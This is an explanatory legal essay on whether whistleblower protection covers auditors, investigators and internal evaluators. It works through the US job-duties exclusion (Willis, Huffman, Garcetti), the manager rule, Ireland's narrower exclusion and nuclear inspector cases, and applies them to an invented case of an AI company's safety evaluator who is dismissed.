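# Does whistleblower protection cover investigators, auditors and internal evaluators?

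## What whistleblower protection is, and why investigators are a hard case

Whistleblower protection is the body of law that forbids employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing. The typical whistleblower is an employee who comes across misconduct outside her own work and reports it to a manager or a government agency. An example is a warehouse clerk who notices false invoices. It is retaliation for the employer to dismiss, demote or threaten the employee because of the report. A report that the law shields is called a protected disclosure.

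Internal auditors, compliance officers, workplace investigators and safety testers do not fit this picture. Employers pay these people, oversight staff for short, to look for faults, so reporting wrongdoing is a normal part of their job. Whether the law protects them depends on the statute, and often on whether they did more than the job required. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", in the text that FindLaw publishes. By contrast, a federal appeals court held in *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998) that a government worker who reported problems as part of his required duties had made no protected disclosure under the Whistleblower Protection Act, the statute for federal employees, as it then stood. The law professor Nancy Modesitt calls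 this rule the job duties exclusion in *The Garcetti Virus* (2011).

Both positions have some merit. Modesitt points out that the employees most likely to notice wrongdoing are those who see it firsthand in their jobs, so a law that leaves them out fails to protect the people best placed to report it. The court in *Willis* feared that ordinary disagreements between supervisors and subordinates would turn into legal claims. When a subordinate's job is to find fault, a large share of those disagreements will be about the subordinate's findings.

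### At-will employment and the patchwork of statutes

Every US state except Montana presumes that employment is at-will. This means an employer can dismiss people whenever it likes and needs no grounds for doing so, provided its reason is not one the law forbids, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most other countries allow dismissal only for cause, so a dismissed auditor there can start by challenging the employer's reason. An American auditor usually has to find a law that made the reason illegal. USAGov's *Termination guidance for employers* lists retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe practices among the illegal reasons, but it only summarizes protection that is spread across many separate laws.

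Judges created part of this protection. In 1959 a California appeal court allowed a suit by a man fired for refusing his employer's instruction to commit perjury. Courts later extended this claim, wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, to people dismissed for reporting a breach of a statute. Modesitt finds that nearly every state recognises some form of the claim, though its limits vary widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001) counted six states, including California, that recognised all three major exceptions to at-will employment, and four (Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Rhode Island) that recognised none.

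Legislatures added the rest of the protections one subject at a time. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War, paid informers a share of the money recovered from fraudulent contractors but did not at first protect their jobs. The Railway Labor Act of 1926 was the first to forbid retaliation, and it protected union activity. Modesitt recounts that environmental and civil rights statutes later gave companies new duties, and that each tended to include its own clause protecting employees who reported a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* notes that Congress added the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to corporate scandals. The heading of the act's retaliation clause refers to employees of publicly traded companies (U.S. Code, *Civil action to protect against retaliation in fraud cases*). Of forty federal laws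 in the Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws*, eleven date from after 1999.

Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for the private sector, and when Modesitt wrote, fewer than half the states had one. Since the federal protections are clauses in regulatory statutes, an industry that Congress has hardly regulated, such as technology, is likely to have no whistleblower law of its own. The House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, in *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, observes that tech workers have no dedicated statute and must rely on others, such as Sarbanes-Oxley or the Occupational Safety and Health Act, where those apply.

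### The parts of a retaliation claim

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, investigates whistleblower complaints under 25 statutes. Its one-page guide, *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025), lists four elements common to all 25 statutes: protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a nexus, or link, between the activity and the action. The first element covers who made the report, what that person believed, what the report was about and who received it.

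A claimant must first be someone the statute covers. Section 1102.5 covers employees. Some federal laws also cover applicants, interns and volunteers, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, but most are limited to the employment relationship. The antitrust whistleblower law also covers contractors, subcontractors and agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026).

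The report must also concern a subject on the statute's list. For section 1102.5, that means a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The Whistleblower Protection Act's list is longer and includes gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The difference matters most for new technology. The legal research group LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that novel AI risks often involve no clear legal violation, so a law limited to violations can miss a danger that no law yet prohibits.

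Protection also depends on who receives the report. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a public agency, including the police, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list newspapers. Two federal laws about asbestos in schools, both in the Congressional Research Service's compilation, show how much the wording can matter. The 1980 law protects an employee who has brought an asbestos problem to the attention of the public, while the later Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act protects information given to "any other person". Read literally, only the later Act gives a claim to a caretaker who told no one but the head teacher.

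Protection can also depend on whether the recipient already knew about the problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's*, a ruling under section 1102.5, the California Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" unlawful conduct to someone who already knows about it (Faegre Drinker, *California Supreme Court*). This matters more to auditors than to most employees, because auditors often report to managers who heard about the problem before they did.

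Section 1102.5 requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. A court may well expect more of a trained auditor than of a clerk when judging whether the belief was reasonable.

The employer's knowledge is the easiest element for oversight staff to show, at least for internal reports, because those reports go to the employer by design. Under OSHA's guide, it is enough that someone who was involved in the decision or influenced it knew or suspected what the employee had done. The adverse action need not be a dismissal. OSHA's *Know Your Rights* includes any action that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern, even a subtle one such as exclusion from important meetings.

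Causation is harder to prove. *FP Snapshot on Workplace Safety*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, sorts the statutes by how strong a link they require between the report and the employer's decision. The strictest standard, which applies under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, is "but for" causation, meaning the employee must prove that the employer would not have acted as it did without the report. A contributing-factor standard is much easier to meet, because the report need only have tended to affect the decision, alone or together with other factors.

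The California Supreme Court's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) shows how much the choice can matter. Wallen Lawson, a territory manager for a paint maker, missed sales targets and received poor evaluations. He also told the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor was ordering him to tint slow-selling paint to the wrong shade, so that the shop would have to sell it off cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, the supervisor and his own superior recommended Lawson's dismissal, and PPG dismissed him. A federal trial court applied an older test, under which Lawson had to show that PPG's stated reason was a pretext, and ruled for the company. The California Supreme Court, answering a question from the federal appeals court, held that the older test does not apply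 in section 1102.5 cases. The employee must show that the whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the decision, even if legitimate reasons contributed too. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons.

Remedies and deadlines also vary. Reinstatement, back pay and legal fees are common remedies. In California, employees can sue for damages and legal fees, and employers also face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. But the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation without giving victims a way to seek relief. Deadlines range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

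### Three kinds of oversight staff

Some people, such as compliance reviewers, internal auditors and engineers who run safety tests, uncover wrongdoing in the course of routine work. One was Willis, the employee in the 1998 case, who checked whether farms complied with a federal soil-protection programme. After his supervisor overruled him in six of the seven cases at issue, he complained, and he later alleged that the agency had retaliated. Routine reviewers can easily prove two parts of a claim, because they are employees and their employer has their reports on file. It is harder for them to show that a report made in the line of duty is a protected disclosure at all. Causation can also be hard to prove. A reviewer who files forty critical reports a year without trouble, and loses her job after the forty-first, has to explain what was different about that one.

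A human-resources officer handling a harassment complaint, or an investigator on an inspector general's staff, starts from somebody else's allegation, so it may be unclear whether they have reported or opposed anything themselves. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, protects employees who oppose discrimination or take part in a proceeding about it. Modesitt describes decisions in which writing down complaints, or assessing them neutrally, was not protected, and another in which a human-resources employee who refused to carry out a discriminatory order was protected. She doubts that the distinction between active and passive involvement is still sound, because in 2009 the Supreme Court protected a woman who had only answered her employer's questions about a colleague's complaint. Reasonable belief is a separate problem, because an investigator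 halfway through an inquiry may not have formed a belief yet, and a good investigator tries not to form one that early.

Outsiders whom a company hires to assess it, such as audit firms, contract testers and outside evaluators of AI models, tend to fail at the first step of a whistleblower claim because they are not covered persons. LawAI reports that leading AI companies frequently rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), while California's law protects only employees. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. A separate firm would have a harder time. Even where a statute covers outsiders, the later parts of a claim suit them poorly, because the company can decline to renew the contract, and reinstatement and back pay assume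 the claimant had a job. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds observes that organisations that could expose another organisation's illegal acts may keep quiet for fear of reprisal.

### An invented example

In this invented case, an employee of a large AI developer in California works as an internal evaluator, testing models for dangerous abilities. She finds that a new model passes 7 of the 10 tasks in a biological-risk test. The company's published safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that passes more than 5. She reports the result and objects to releasing the model without the safeguards. She then raises the matter with more senior managers and later outside the company, and loses her job.

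| Day | What happens | Who receives it | Did her job require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She files her test report | The usual internal channel | Yes |
| 7 | She objects at the release meeting | The people deciding on the release | Arguable |
| 20 | She writes to the board | The company's directors | Probably not |
| 30 | She writes to the state Attorney General | A public authority | No |
| 45 | The company dismisses her | | |

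The framework has legal force under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. A release without the safeguards could therefore violate it, which brings her objection within the subjects that section 1102.5 covers. It is less clear whether the section covers her day 0 report, because the report records a score and nobody has broken a rule when she files it.

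Her letter to the Attorney General has the opposite weakness. Its subject and recipient are about as likely to qualify for protection as any could be, but the letter cannot have been the reason for her dismissal if nobody involved in the decision knew or suspected that she had written it. The board letter avoids that problem if the directors passed it on to the managers who dismissed her. The timing helps her, because she was dismissed only 15 days after the letter to the Attorney General. It would help less if the company could show that it had decided after the release meeting to dismiss her.

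If the law protects only the two letters, the company's best defence may be to admit that it dismissed her for the test report, though that admission would lose the case if the law protects the report as well.

Courts, legislatures and scholars have given four main answers to the question her dismissal raises:

- Not covered: reporting the test result was her job, and doing one's job is not whistleblowing, so she has a claim only for what she did beyond it.
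- Covered like anyone else: her duties make no difference, and each of her reports counts if it would count coming from any other employee.
- Covered on conditions: the law can protect her reports, but only if she meets an extra requirement for oversight staff, such as stepping outside the role or offering stronger proof of retaliation.
- Protect the role itself: the law should forbid the company to punish her for carrying out the evaluation, whether or not she ever reported anything.

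## The view that doing one's job is not whistleblowing

On this view, whistleblower law should not cover reports that people make as part of their jobs. The argument is that the law is meant for criticism the employer neither requested nor welcomes, and works badly for reports the employer ordered and paid for.

Part of the argument is that the employer owns the work. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a case about a prosecutor's memo, the majority described discipline over such a document as control over "what the employer itself has commissioned or created". A company also commissions its audit reports, so it may judge whether the sampling was sound and whether the conclusions follow. An auditor who lists thirty trivial errors and misses a large fraud has done the job badly, and her manager has to be able to tell her so. This reasoning justifies discipline for bad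 work, but not obviously for a finding that was accurate and unwelcome. Much of the dispute is about how well a court can tell those situations apart.

Another part of the argument is that an employer may not realise when someone whose job is to report problems is blowing the whistle. A warehouse clerk who reports false invoices has done something unusual, so a sensible manager will take advice before disciplining her, but an auditor's critical finding looks much like her earlier ones. *Twitter Whistleblower Claim Is Cautionary Tale For Employers* (Keating, Cesaratto and Krezmien, 2022) makes this point about cybersecurity staff, who routinely criticise safeguards and argue about levels of risk. It advises employers to clarify whether the employee is alleging a breach of the law. The problem is real but limited, since a manager who dismisses an auditor for what her audit found knows why he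 is doing it, and that satisfies the knowledge element of a retaliation claim.

Judges have worried most about lawsuits. The most precise version of this worry is in a footnote to the Federal Circuit's *Kenneth Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001). Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee can show that a report contributed to her punishment by showing that the responsible official knew of the report and acted soon after it. For someone whose job is to report, both conditions hold almost all the time. If an investigator files a report every Friday and her employer reads it, any discipline will come within a week of a report the employer knew about. The court concluded that any discipline of such an employee would be presumptively illegal, and it thought it highly unlikely that Congress had intended this. The judges cited no figures on how often such claims arise. Employers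 could also rebut the presumption, though they would have to do so each time. Most courts, as Modesitt notes, let an employer escape liability by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Littler's *Can an employee claim retaliation for whistleblowing*, a briefing from an employers' law firm, illustrates the worry with an invented case. A company asks its in-house lawyer to handle a matter involving bribery of foreign officials. She recommends a long list of remedies, and the company adopts many but not all of them. Later she applies for a promotion, does not get it, and sues for retaliation. Littler says "it depends" whether she can do this, because courts are divided.

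### Willis and Huffman

The rule began with the Federal Circuit's *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), the soil-protection case mentioned earlier. In 1992 William Willis inspected 77 farms in Iowa and found 16 of them out of compliance. On appeal, the agency excused six of the farms because of unusual conditions or alternative conservation practices, and its inspector general later upheld those decisions. Meanwhile Willis's supervisor criticised the quality reviews of his office, and Willis wrote back rejecting every criticism and accusing the supervisor of harassing him. In May 1993 a more senior manager ordered him to move to a post of the same grade in another town. Willis retired instead, although the manager told him before the paperwork was complete that he could stay where he was.

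Willis wrote to outside bodies only after he retired, alleging that his superiors had manipulated the rules in the farmers' favour. Those letters came too late to have caused anything that had happened to him. The court held that neither his complaints to his supervisors nor his inspection findings counted as whistleblowing. It saw the complaints as ordinary workplace disagreement. It discounted the findings because inspecting farms was his job and, in its view, doing that job had not put him at personal risk for the public good.

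The exclusion is easy to defend on the facts of *Willis*. Willis, an inspector, made findings about farmers, not misconduct in government, and two internal reviews had gone against him. The case therefore does not test what should happen when an inspector is right and his superiors want him to be wrong.

Kenneth Huffman's case came closer to that test. He was Assistant Inspector General at the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that runs the federal civil service, and he alleged that his office removed him because of four memoranda he had sent to the inspector general, Patrick McFarland. In them he accused McFarland himself of, among other things, choosing a candidate for a senior post in advance. He also accused colleagues, including a manager who he claimed had told three auditors to falsify their job applications.

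The Federal Circuit held that telling a wrongdoer about his own wrongdoing is not a disclosure, because he already knows about it. Huffman's accusations against McFarland, made to McFarland himself, therefore did not qualify. This rule is separate from the job-duties exclusion but affects the same people, since auditors often report their findings first to the manager responsible for the fault. The accusations against colleagues could qualify, even if McFarland had no power to correct the problem. Whether they did depended on Huffman's duties, and the court distinguished three situations. The last column of the table applies them to the invented evaluator described earlier, assuming a law with the *Huffman* rule covered her.

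| What the employee does | Protected? | The invented evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports wrongdoing that she is assigned to investigate, through the normal channel | No | Her test report |
| Has the same assignment, but reports outside the normal channel | Yes | Her letters to the board and the Attorney General |
| Reports wrongdoing that she is obliged to report, though investigating it is not among her assigned duties | Yes | Perhaps her objection at the release meeting, if objecting was not part of her assigned work |

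The court did not decide which row described Huffman's memoranda and sent that question back to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the body that first hears such cases. It found the Act's wording ambiguous about normal duties and relied on the Act's purpose, which it took to be protecting people who go "above and beyond the call of duty". But in 1994 a Senate committee had written that the Act covered any disclosure regardless of setting, in direct reply to a question about an auditor handing a report to his supervisor. A member of the House had also said that a protected disclosure may be part of an employee's job duties. The court gave these statements no weight because Congress had not changed the relevant wording that year.

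Officials responsible for applying the Act disagreed with the courts' interpretation of it. Beth Slavet, vice chair of the Merit Systems Protection Board, had already written in the Board's *Kenneth D. Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* that the precedents binding her did not faithfully carry out Congress's intent. Five days after the appeal ruling, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Expresses Concern Over Court's Narrow Interpretation* (2001) publicised the objections of its head, Elaine Kaplan, whose agency was responsible for protecting federal whistleblowers.

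Later decisions widened the exclusion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bivings v. Department of the Army*, an administrative judge found that an army employee's reports were unprotected because his job was to identify areas where compliance could be improved and to help installations improve it. The appeals court affirmed without an opinion. In 2006, Modesitt reports, the Federal Circuit extended the exclusion to an investigator who had voluntarily followed up an earlier report of wrongdoing, reasoning that follow-up is a normal part of the job even when nobody requires it. This extension is hard to reconcile with the purpose of protecting people who do more than their duty.

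### How a constitutional ruling spread to statutes

Richard Ceballos was a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles. A defence lawyer told him there were problems with a warrant in a pending case. Ceballos looked into it, as deputies in his position often did, and concluded that the warrant contained serious misrepresentations. He wrote a memo about the case and recommended dropping the charges. His supervisors rejected the recommendation after a heated meeting, and he alleged that they then retaliated against him.

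Ceballos sued under the First Amendment, which gives government employees some protection when they speak as citizens on matters of public concern. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. The majority held that he did not write the memo as a citizen, because his job required him to write it. The distinction came from a lower-court judge who, according to Ellis & Winters' *US Supreme Court Review*, had argued that public employees have no personal interest in what they say while carrying out routine obligations. The majority also feared that a ruling for Ceballos would give judges a permanent and intrusive role in supervising how officials talk to their superiors.

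Four of the nine justices dissented, and the decision drew heavy criticism. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Finds No First Amendment Protection for Government Employee Speech* observes that the distinction seems backwards, since it withdraws protection when employees speak about what they know best, but finds the ruling less illogical than it sounds. The ruling is easiest to defend as one about citizenship, because the Constitution guarantees a right to speak as a member of the public, and a memo to one's boss is a poor example of such speech.

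*Garcetti* concerned the free-speech rights of public employees, so it should have had little effect on how courts read whistleblower statutes, which guarantee something different. Modesitt says the difference lies in who weighs the competing interests. Judges created public employees' free-speech rights and have always had to balance them against the employer's interests. With a statute, the legislature has already done that balancing, and a court that adds an exclusion reweighs those interests.

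The idea spread anyway. Modesitt found four cases in the five years between *Huffman* and *Garcetti* in which employers asked a court to read *Huffman* into a state whistleblower law. Only one, in Texas, produced a ruling on the point, and the employer lost. She found thirteen such cases in roughly the five years after *Garcetti*. By 2011 the Minnesota Supreme Court, appeal courts in Ohio and Louisiana, and a trial court in California had accepted the exclusion. Connecticut's courts had refused to apply it to private employees, and an Arizona appeal court had rejected it.

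She attributes much of this to publicity. Before 2006 the exclusion was known mainly to lawyers who handled federal employment cases. That year the majority in *Garcetti* said that whistleblower statutes would still protect employees such as Ceballos. Justice Souter replied in dissent that courts had already held federal employees unprotected for the same kind of speech, and he cited *Willis* and *Huffman*. Any employer's lawyer who read the dissent could then use those two precedents on the federal statute to argue that a state law should be read the same way.

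The numbers are small, and *Garcetti* cannot explain everything. A year before that decision, in *Sasse v. Department of Labor* (2005), another federal appeals court adopted the *Huffman* rule for three environmental laws in a case brought by a federal prosecutor of environmental crimes. But what happened in Minnesota fits Modesitt's account well. For about a decade, the state's courts had asked whether an employee made a report in good faith, meaning with the purpose of exposing illegality. *Kidwell v. Sybaritic* concerned an employee responsible for legal compliance, and nobody cited *Garcetti* or *Huffman* in the briefs to the appeal court in 2008. By the time the case reached the state supreme court, both featured heavily, and in 2010 the judges adopted *Huffman*'s categories while denying that they were creating a blanket rule.

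An Ohio court openly took this view to limit the number of claims. The plaintiff in *Haddox v. Ohio Attorney General* (2008) was a state attorney who said she had been demoted for reporting that a subordinate had misstated her working hours. The court worried that if this counted as whistleblowing, every supervisor's report could lead to a lawsuit. That worry is understandable on those facts, but the Ohio statute names supervisors among the people to whom an employee may report, which suggests that the legislature expected ordinary internal reports to count.

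### The manager rule

American employment law developed its own version of the exclusion under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, which protects employees who file a complaint, bring a claim or testify. In Modesitt's account of *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a human-resources employee had warned her company that it might be breaking the Act. A federal appeals court held that she had only given advice and had not complained for herself or helped other employees to complain. To be protected, the court said, she would have had to "step outside" her role.

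That phrase can mean two things. It may mean that the employee has to take a position against the company, which she can do while performing her job. Modesitt says courts generally understood it this way until *Garcetti*, and in one case a human-resources employee won protection by refusing an order that would have violated the Act. It may also mean that she has to do something outside her job. The invented evaluator's objection at the release meeting easily meets the first test, but it fails the second if her job description includes advising on releases.

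The Eleventh Circuit applied the rule to an investigator in *Janet Brush v. Sears Holdings Corporation* (2012). Brush was responsible for reducing risks to staff and merchandise at 20 stores, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Brush v. Sears Holdings Corp*. In September 2007 an assistant at one of the stores complained to Brush that the store's head was sexually harassing her. Brush passed the complaint on, and Sears suspended the man. JD Supra says Sears then told Brush and a male colleague to interview the assistant. The assistant said her supervisor had raped her, according to Parker Poe's *Eleventh Circuit Says Title VII's Anti-Retaliation Procedures Do Not Protect Internal Investigators* (2012). Brush objected to how Sears was responding and later lost her job.

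Employment Law Worldview's *Management Employees Critical of Company Investigations Are Not Protected by Title VII* explains that Title VII's protection for taking part in a proceeding did not cover Brush because no claim was pending before an agency or a court when Sears dismissed her. Title VII also protects opposing discrimination, but Evans, writing for the law firm FordHarrison, reports that the court found Brush had not opposed an unlawful employment practice. Evans adds that the court also adopted the manager rule, under which disagreement that a manager voices in the course of her regular duties is not protected.

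The answer about unlawful practices might have decided the case by itself. Title VII forbids harassment, but a company can handle a harassment complaint badly without discriminating against anyone, so a colleague with no investigative duties might have lost on the same ground. The manager rule went further. After *Brush*, the 2009 Supreme Court ruling mentioned earlier still protected an employee who answered questions about harassment, but, oddly, the investigator who asked them and pressed the company to act on the answers had no protection.

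The Eleventh Circuit marked its opinion in *Brush* "do not publish", so the opinion did not bind later panels. Even so, the National Law Review reported that most federal appeals courts had some form of the manager rule when the Supreme Court declined to hear Brush's appeal in January 2013. The EEOC (2021), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, argued in a brief that the decision was unpersuasive and that existing safeguards protect employers from weak claims. The Eleventh Circuit then rejected the manager rule under Title VII in *Patterson v. Georgia Pacific* (2022).

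Similar reasoning appears outside discrimination law. Keating and colleagues describe *Riddle v. First Tennessee Bank* (2011), in which a corporate security investigator reported an employee's misconduct to his supervisors. A federal trial court found that this was not protected activity because he had not stepped outside his role and taken some further action. Keating and colleagues treat *Riddle* as a departure from a line of Sarbanes-Oxley decisions that hold job duties irrelevant to protection.

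*Johnson v. Board of Education Retirement System of City of New York* concerned an information-technology manager who held his job for less than a year. According to Workforce Bulletin, an employers' law blog, he reported a superior's misuse of the employer's computers to the school district's Special Commissioner for Investigation, and the superior was demoted as a result. He also reported that a technology supplier was not fulfilling its contract and might be using malware to get into the employer's systems. The employer dismissed him about four months later. He sued for retaliation and lost without a trial, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, affirmed.

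According to the blog, this was because detecting such problems was his job. It recommends the distinction between whistleblowing and "issue spotting" to employers who want to manage underperforming staff in information technology, compliance, internal audit and legal departments. But the test it quotes from the trial court was whether the speaker meant to blow the whistle on wrongdoing or was simply raising issues related to his job. This test of intention differs from *Huffman*, under which a report to a special commissioner might well have counted as a report outside the normal channel. An auditor who has read the judgment can also easily satisfy the test on paper by adding a sentence to each report saying that she intends to expose wrongdoing, which leaves the employer with more disputed reports than before.

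### Ireland's narrower exclusion

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 includes a version of the exclusion. The Act protects workers who report a "relevant wrongdoing". Under section 5(5), a matter is not a relevant wrongdoing if it is the function of the worker or the worker's employer to detect, investigate or prosecute it. This does not apply if the matter consists of or involves an act or omission by the employer.

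The exception greatly narrows the exclusion. If a tax inspector reports to her office that a restaurant is hiding income, she is doing her job, and the Act does not treat the hidden income as something she can blow the whistle on. If her office agrees to ignore the restaurant because its owner is a friend of the director, that is the employer's own conduct and the exclusion does not apply. An internal auditor nearly always reports on her own company's acts or omissions, so section 5(5) should rarely stop her. The invented evaluator is also reporting on the company's own conduct once it plans to release the model without the safeguards it promised.

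The Irish exclusion is most likely to affect people who examine someone other than their employer, such as regulators' inspectors and the staff of outside audit firms. When an audit firm's employee finds fraud at a client, detecting that fraud is her firm's function, and the fraud is not her employer's. By contrast, *Huffman*'s leading example of an unprotected report comes from an officer who investigates crime by other government employees, which is wrongdoing inside the employer. If the concern is that routine findings will overload the system, the Irish wording shows that a legislature can address at least part of it without removing protection from internal auditors.

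### Modesitt's objections and what a defender can reply

Modesitt first argues against *Huffman* from the wording of the statute, and has the better of that argument. In 1989 Congress changed the protected act from "a disclosure" to "any disclosure", and a Senate committee explained that it would be inappropriate to protect disclosures only if employees made them for certain purposes or to certain people. A defender of *Huffman* can answer that a disclosure has to reveal something hidden. That justifies excluding reports made to the wrongdoer, but an auditor's finding usually does reveal something hidden, and the *Huffman* court admitted that dictionaries were of little help in deciding whether reports made as part of normal duties are disclosures.

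She also attacks the premise in *Willis* that doing one's job carries no risk. An employee needs no protection if her supervisor wants to hear about all wrongdoing or does not care. Other supervisors would rather not know, and an employee working for one of them risks her job by carrying out her duties. Such a supervisor may be involved in the wrongdoing or afraid for his own position. The defender replies that she can go outside the normal channel once she sees that the supervisor is hostile, and *Huffman* will protect her from then on. But the punishment is often the first sign of hostility, and by then the only report that could have caused it is the one she made through the normal channel, which is unprotected.

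Pushing employees to report externally also causes problems. Modesitt cites a study in which only 30 per cent of whistleblowers said they would report externally, and other research finding that those who do are more likely to suffer retaliation. An employee who takes confidential material to outsiders can also lose her protection, as happened to one claimant under Sarbanes-Oxley. For the employer, a report to a newspaper is usually worse than a report to a manager who could have fixed the problem quietly. Ludington, in *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, makes the same criticism of the Supreme Court's ruling, which she reads as meaning that public employees should write or leak to the press if they want to keep their jobs. A defender can say that external reporting at least gives clear notice and makes the rule easy to apply. Modesitt concedes that a court can usually settle what someone's job was without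 a trial, but she does not think convenience justifies removing a protection that the legislature granted.

She also objects that employers could write a duty to report into everyone's job description and so strip the whole workforce of protection. Under *Huffman*, a general duty to report does not remove protection unless the employee also has the assigned task, which partly answers this objection. The answer is weaker for an employee whose employer specifically assigns her the task.

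The hardest disagreement is about discipline. Modesitt accepts that employers have a legitimate interest in dismissing poor performers and in ending arguments that have gone on long enough, but she thinks existing law is enough to protect that interest. A judge or jury can decide whether the employer really acted because of poor work or because of the report, and an employee who keeps pressing a concern in an unduly disruptive way can lose protection.

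This works well for the warehouse clerk, whose lateness has nothing to do with the invoices she reported, but an auditor's reports are her work. If her manager says he dismissed her because her last three reports were careless, the employer has to prove what it would have done if she had not written them. This difficulty is the best remaining argument for the exclusion. But the exclusion does far more than ease the employer's burden of proof, because it also protects a manager who admits that the auditor's findings were correct and that he dismissed her for them.

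### Where the exclusion still applies in 2026

The exclusion is most secure in constitutional law. *Garcetti* still governs First Amendment claims, so an internal auditor at a state agency who reports through her usual channel has no free-speech claim based on the report. The ruling does not bind private employers, because the First Amendment restricts only government.

Congress has replaced the *Huffman* rule for most federal employees and now requires extra proof of retaliation only from staff whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. *Sasse* applies to the Clean Air Act, the Solid Waste Disposal Act and the Federal Water Pollution Control Act in the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan. Keating and colleagues were still citing it in 2022. The manager rule is best established in wage-and-hour cases, where it began. It is losing support under Title VII, and the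 U.S. Department of Justice has urged an appeals court to join the circuits that reject it.

State law is harder to summarise, and Modesitt's 2011 count is no longer reliable. California, where a trial court had accepted the exclusion, now has the opposite rule in section 1102.5. An auditor in another state has to check that state's statute and the latest decisions on it. Littler tells employers that the answer will often depend on the company's location and industry and on whether its shares trade publicly.

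## The view that a person's job makes no difference

On this view, an auditor's report is a protected disclosure whenever the same report from any other employee would be, though she still has to prove the rest of her claim.

Suppose an electrician at a power station notices a cracked weld and tells the site manager. The inspector assigned to that weld finds the same crack and tells the same manager, who dismisses them both for reporting it. Under the job-duties exclusion, only the electrician has a claim, although the inspector knows more about welds and the public relies on him more. If the inspector had kept quiet, the manager could have dismissed him for neglecting his duty.

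The practical purpose of protection is to stop employers from suppressing information by threatening people's jobs, and the threat works at least as well on an inspector who reports faults every week as on an electrician who volunteers a report. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the inspector did not volunteer, but they are then treating protection as a reward for courage.

Another argument for this view is that most whistleblower statutes protect "an employee" or "any employee" and make no exception for particular occupations. Legislatures can write exceptions when they want them, as Ireland's did. The American nuclear whistleblower law excludes employees who deliberately cause a safety violation without direction from their employer, but it has no exception for inspectors.

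### Nuclear inspectors in court

Nuclear quality inspectors are the closest older parallel to AI developers' internal evaluators. Federal regulations require companies that build or run nuclear plants to have inspectors with "sufficient authority and organizational freedom to identify quality problems". The company pays these inspectors, and their findings delay its work and cost it money.

In 1978 Congress added a whistleblower provision to the Energy Reorganization Act, the law that governs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It protected employees who started, testified in or assisted in a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, or who assisted in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. It did not mention reports to the employer, and the courts soon disagreed about whether it covered them.

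The dispute began with the Ninth Circuit's *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc.* (1984). Robert Mackowiak inspected work for a subcontractor installing heating and ventilation at a nuclear plant in Richland, Washington. When he found a faulty item, he had to red-tag it and file a non-conformance report, and work could not resume until the engineers had dealt with the report. In September 1981 he and his wife, also an inspector there, described quality problems to NRC investigators at the couple's home. In October, on the day the investigators discussed the allegations with company officials, the company gave him a written warning about his attitude and moved him to another shift.

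In December Mackowiak filed a query about possible falsification of records, a subject that NRC investigators later identified as an area of non-compliance. The following month the main contractor ordered a layoff of about eight per cent. Under the union contract, the company had to lay off the most recently hired first if their ability was substantially equal. It laid off Mackowiak before less senior inspectors because of his "attitudinal problems", although it had described his expertise as excellent in a warning.

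The Secretary of Labor, whose department decides these claims, found that Mackowiak's internal complaints were protected and had contributed to his dismissal, but that the company would have dismissed him anyway. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the complaints were protected. It relied on an earlier decision protecting internal complaints under a similar mine-safety law, and it thought the case for protecting nuclear inspectors was stronger because the NRC's system depends on them. The company objected that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. The court replied that the ruling only stopped employers from dismissing inspectors "because they do their jobs too well".

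The court sent the case back for the Secretary to decide whether the company would have dismissed Mackowiak if he had not made the protected reports. The judges thought some of his conduct, such as red-tagging a tool store without authority, was probably unprotected, while the query about falsified records was arguably protected. The Secretary had not separated the two.

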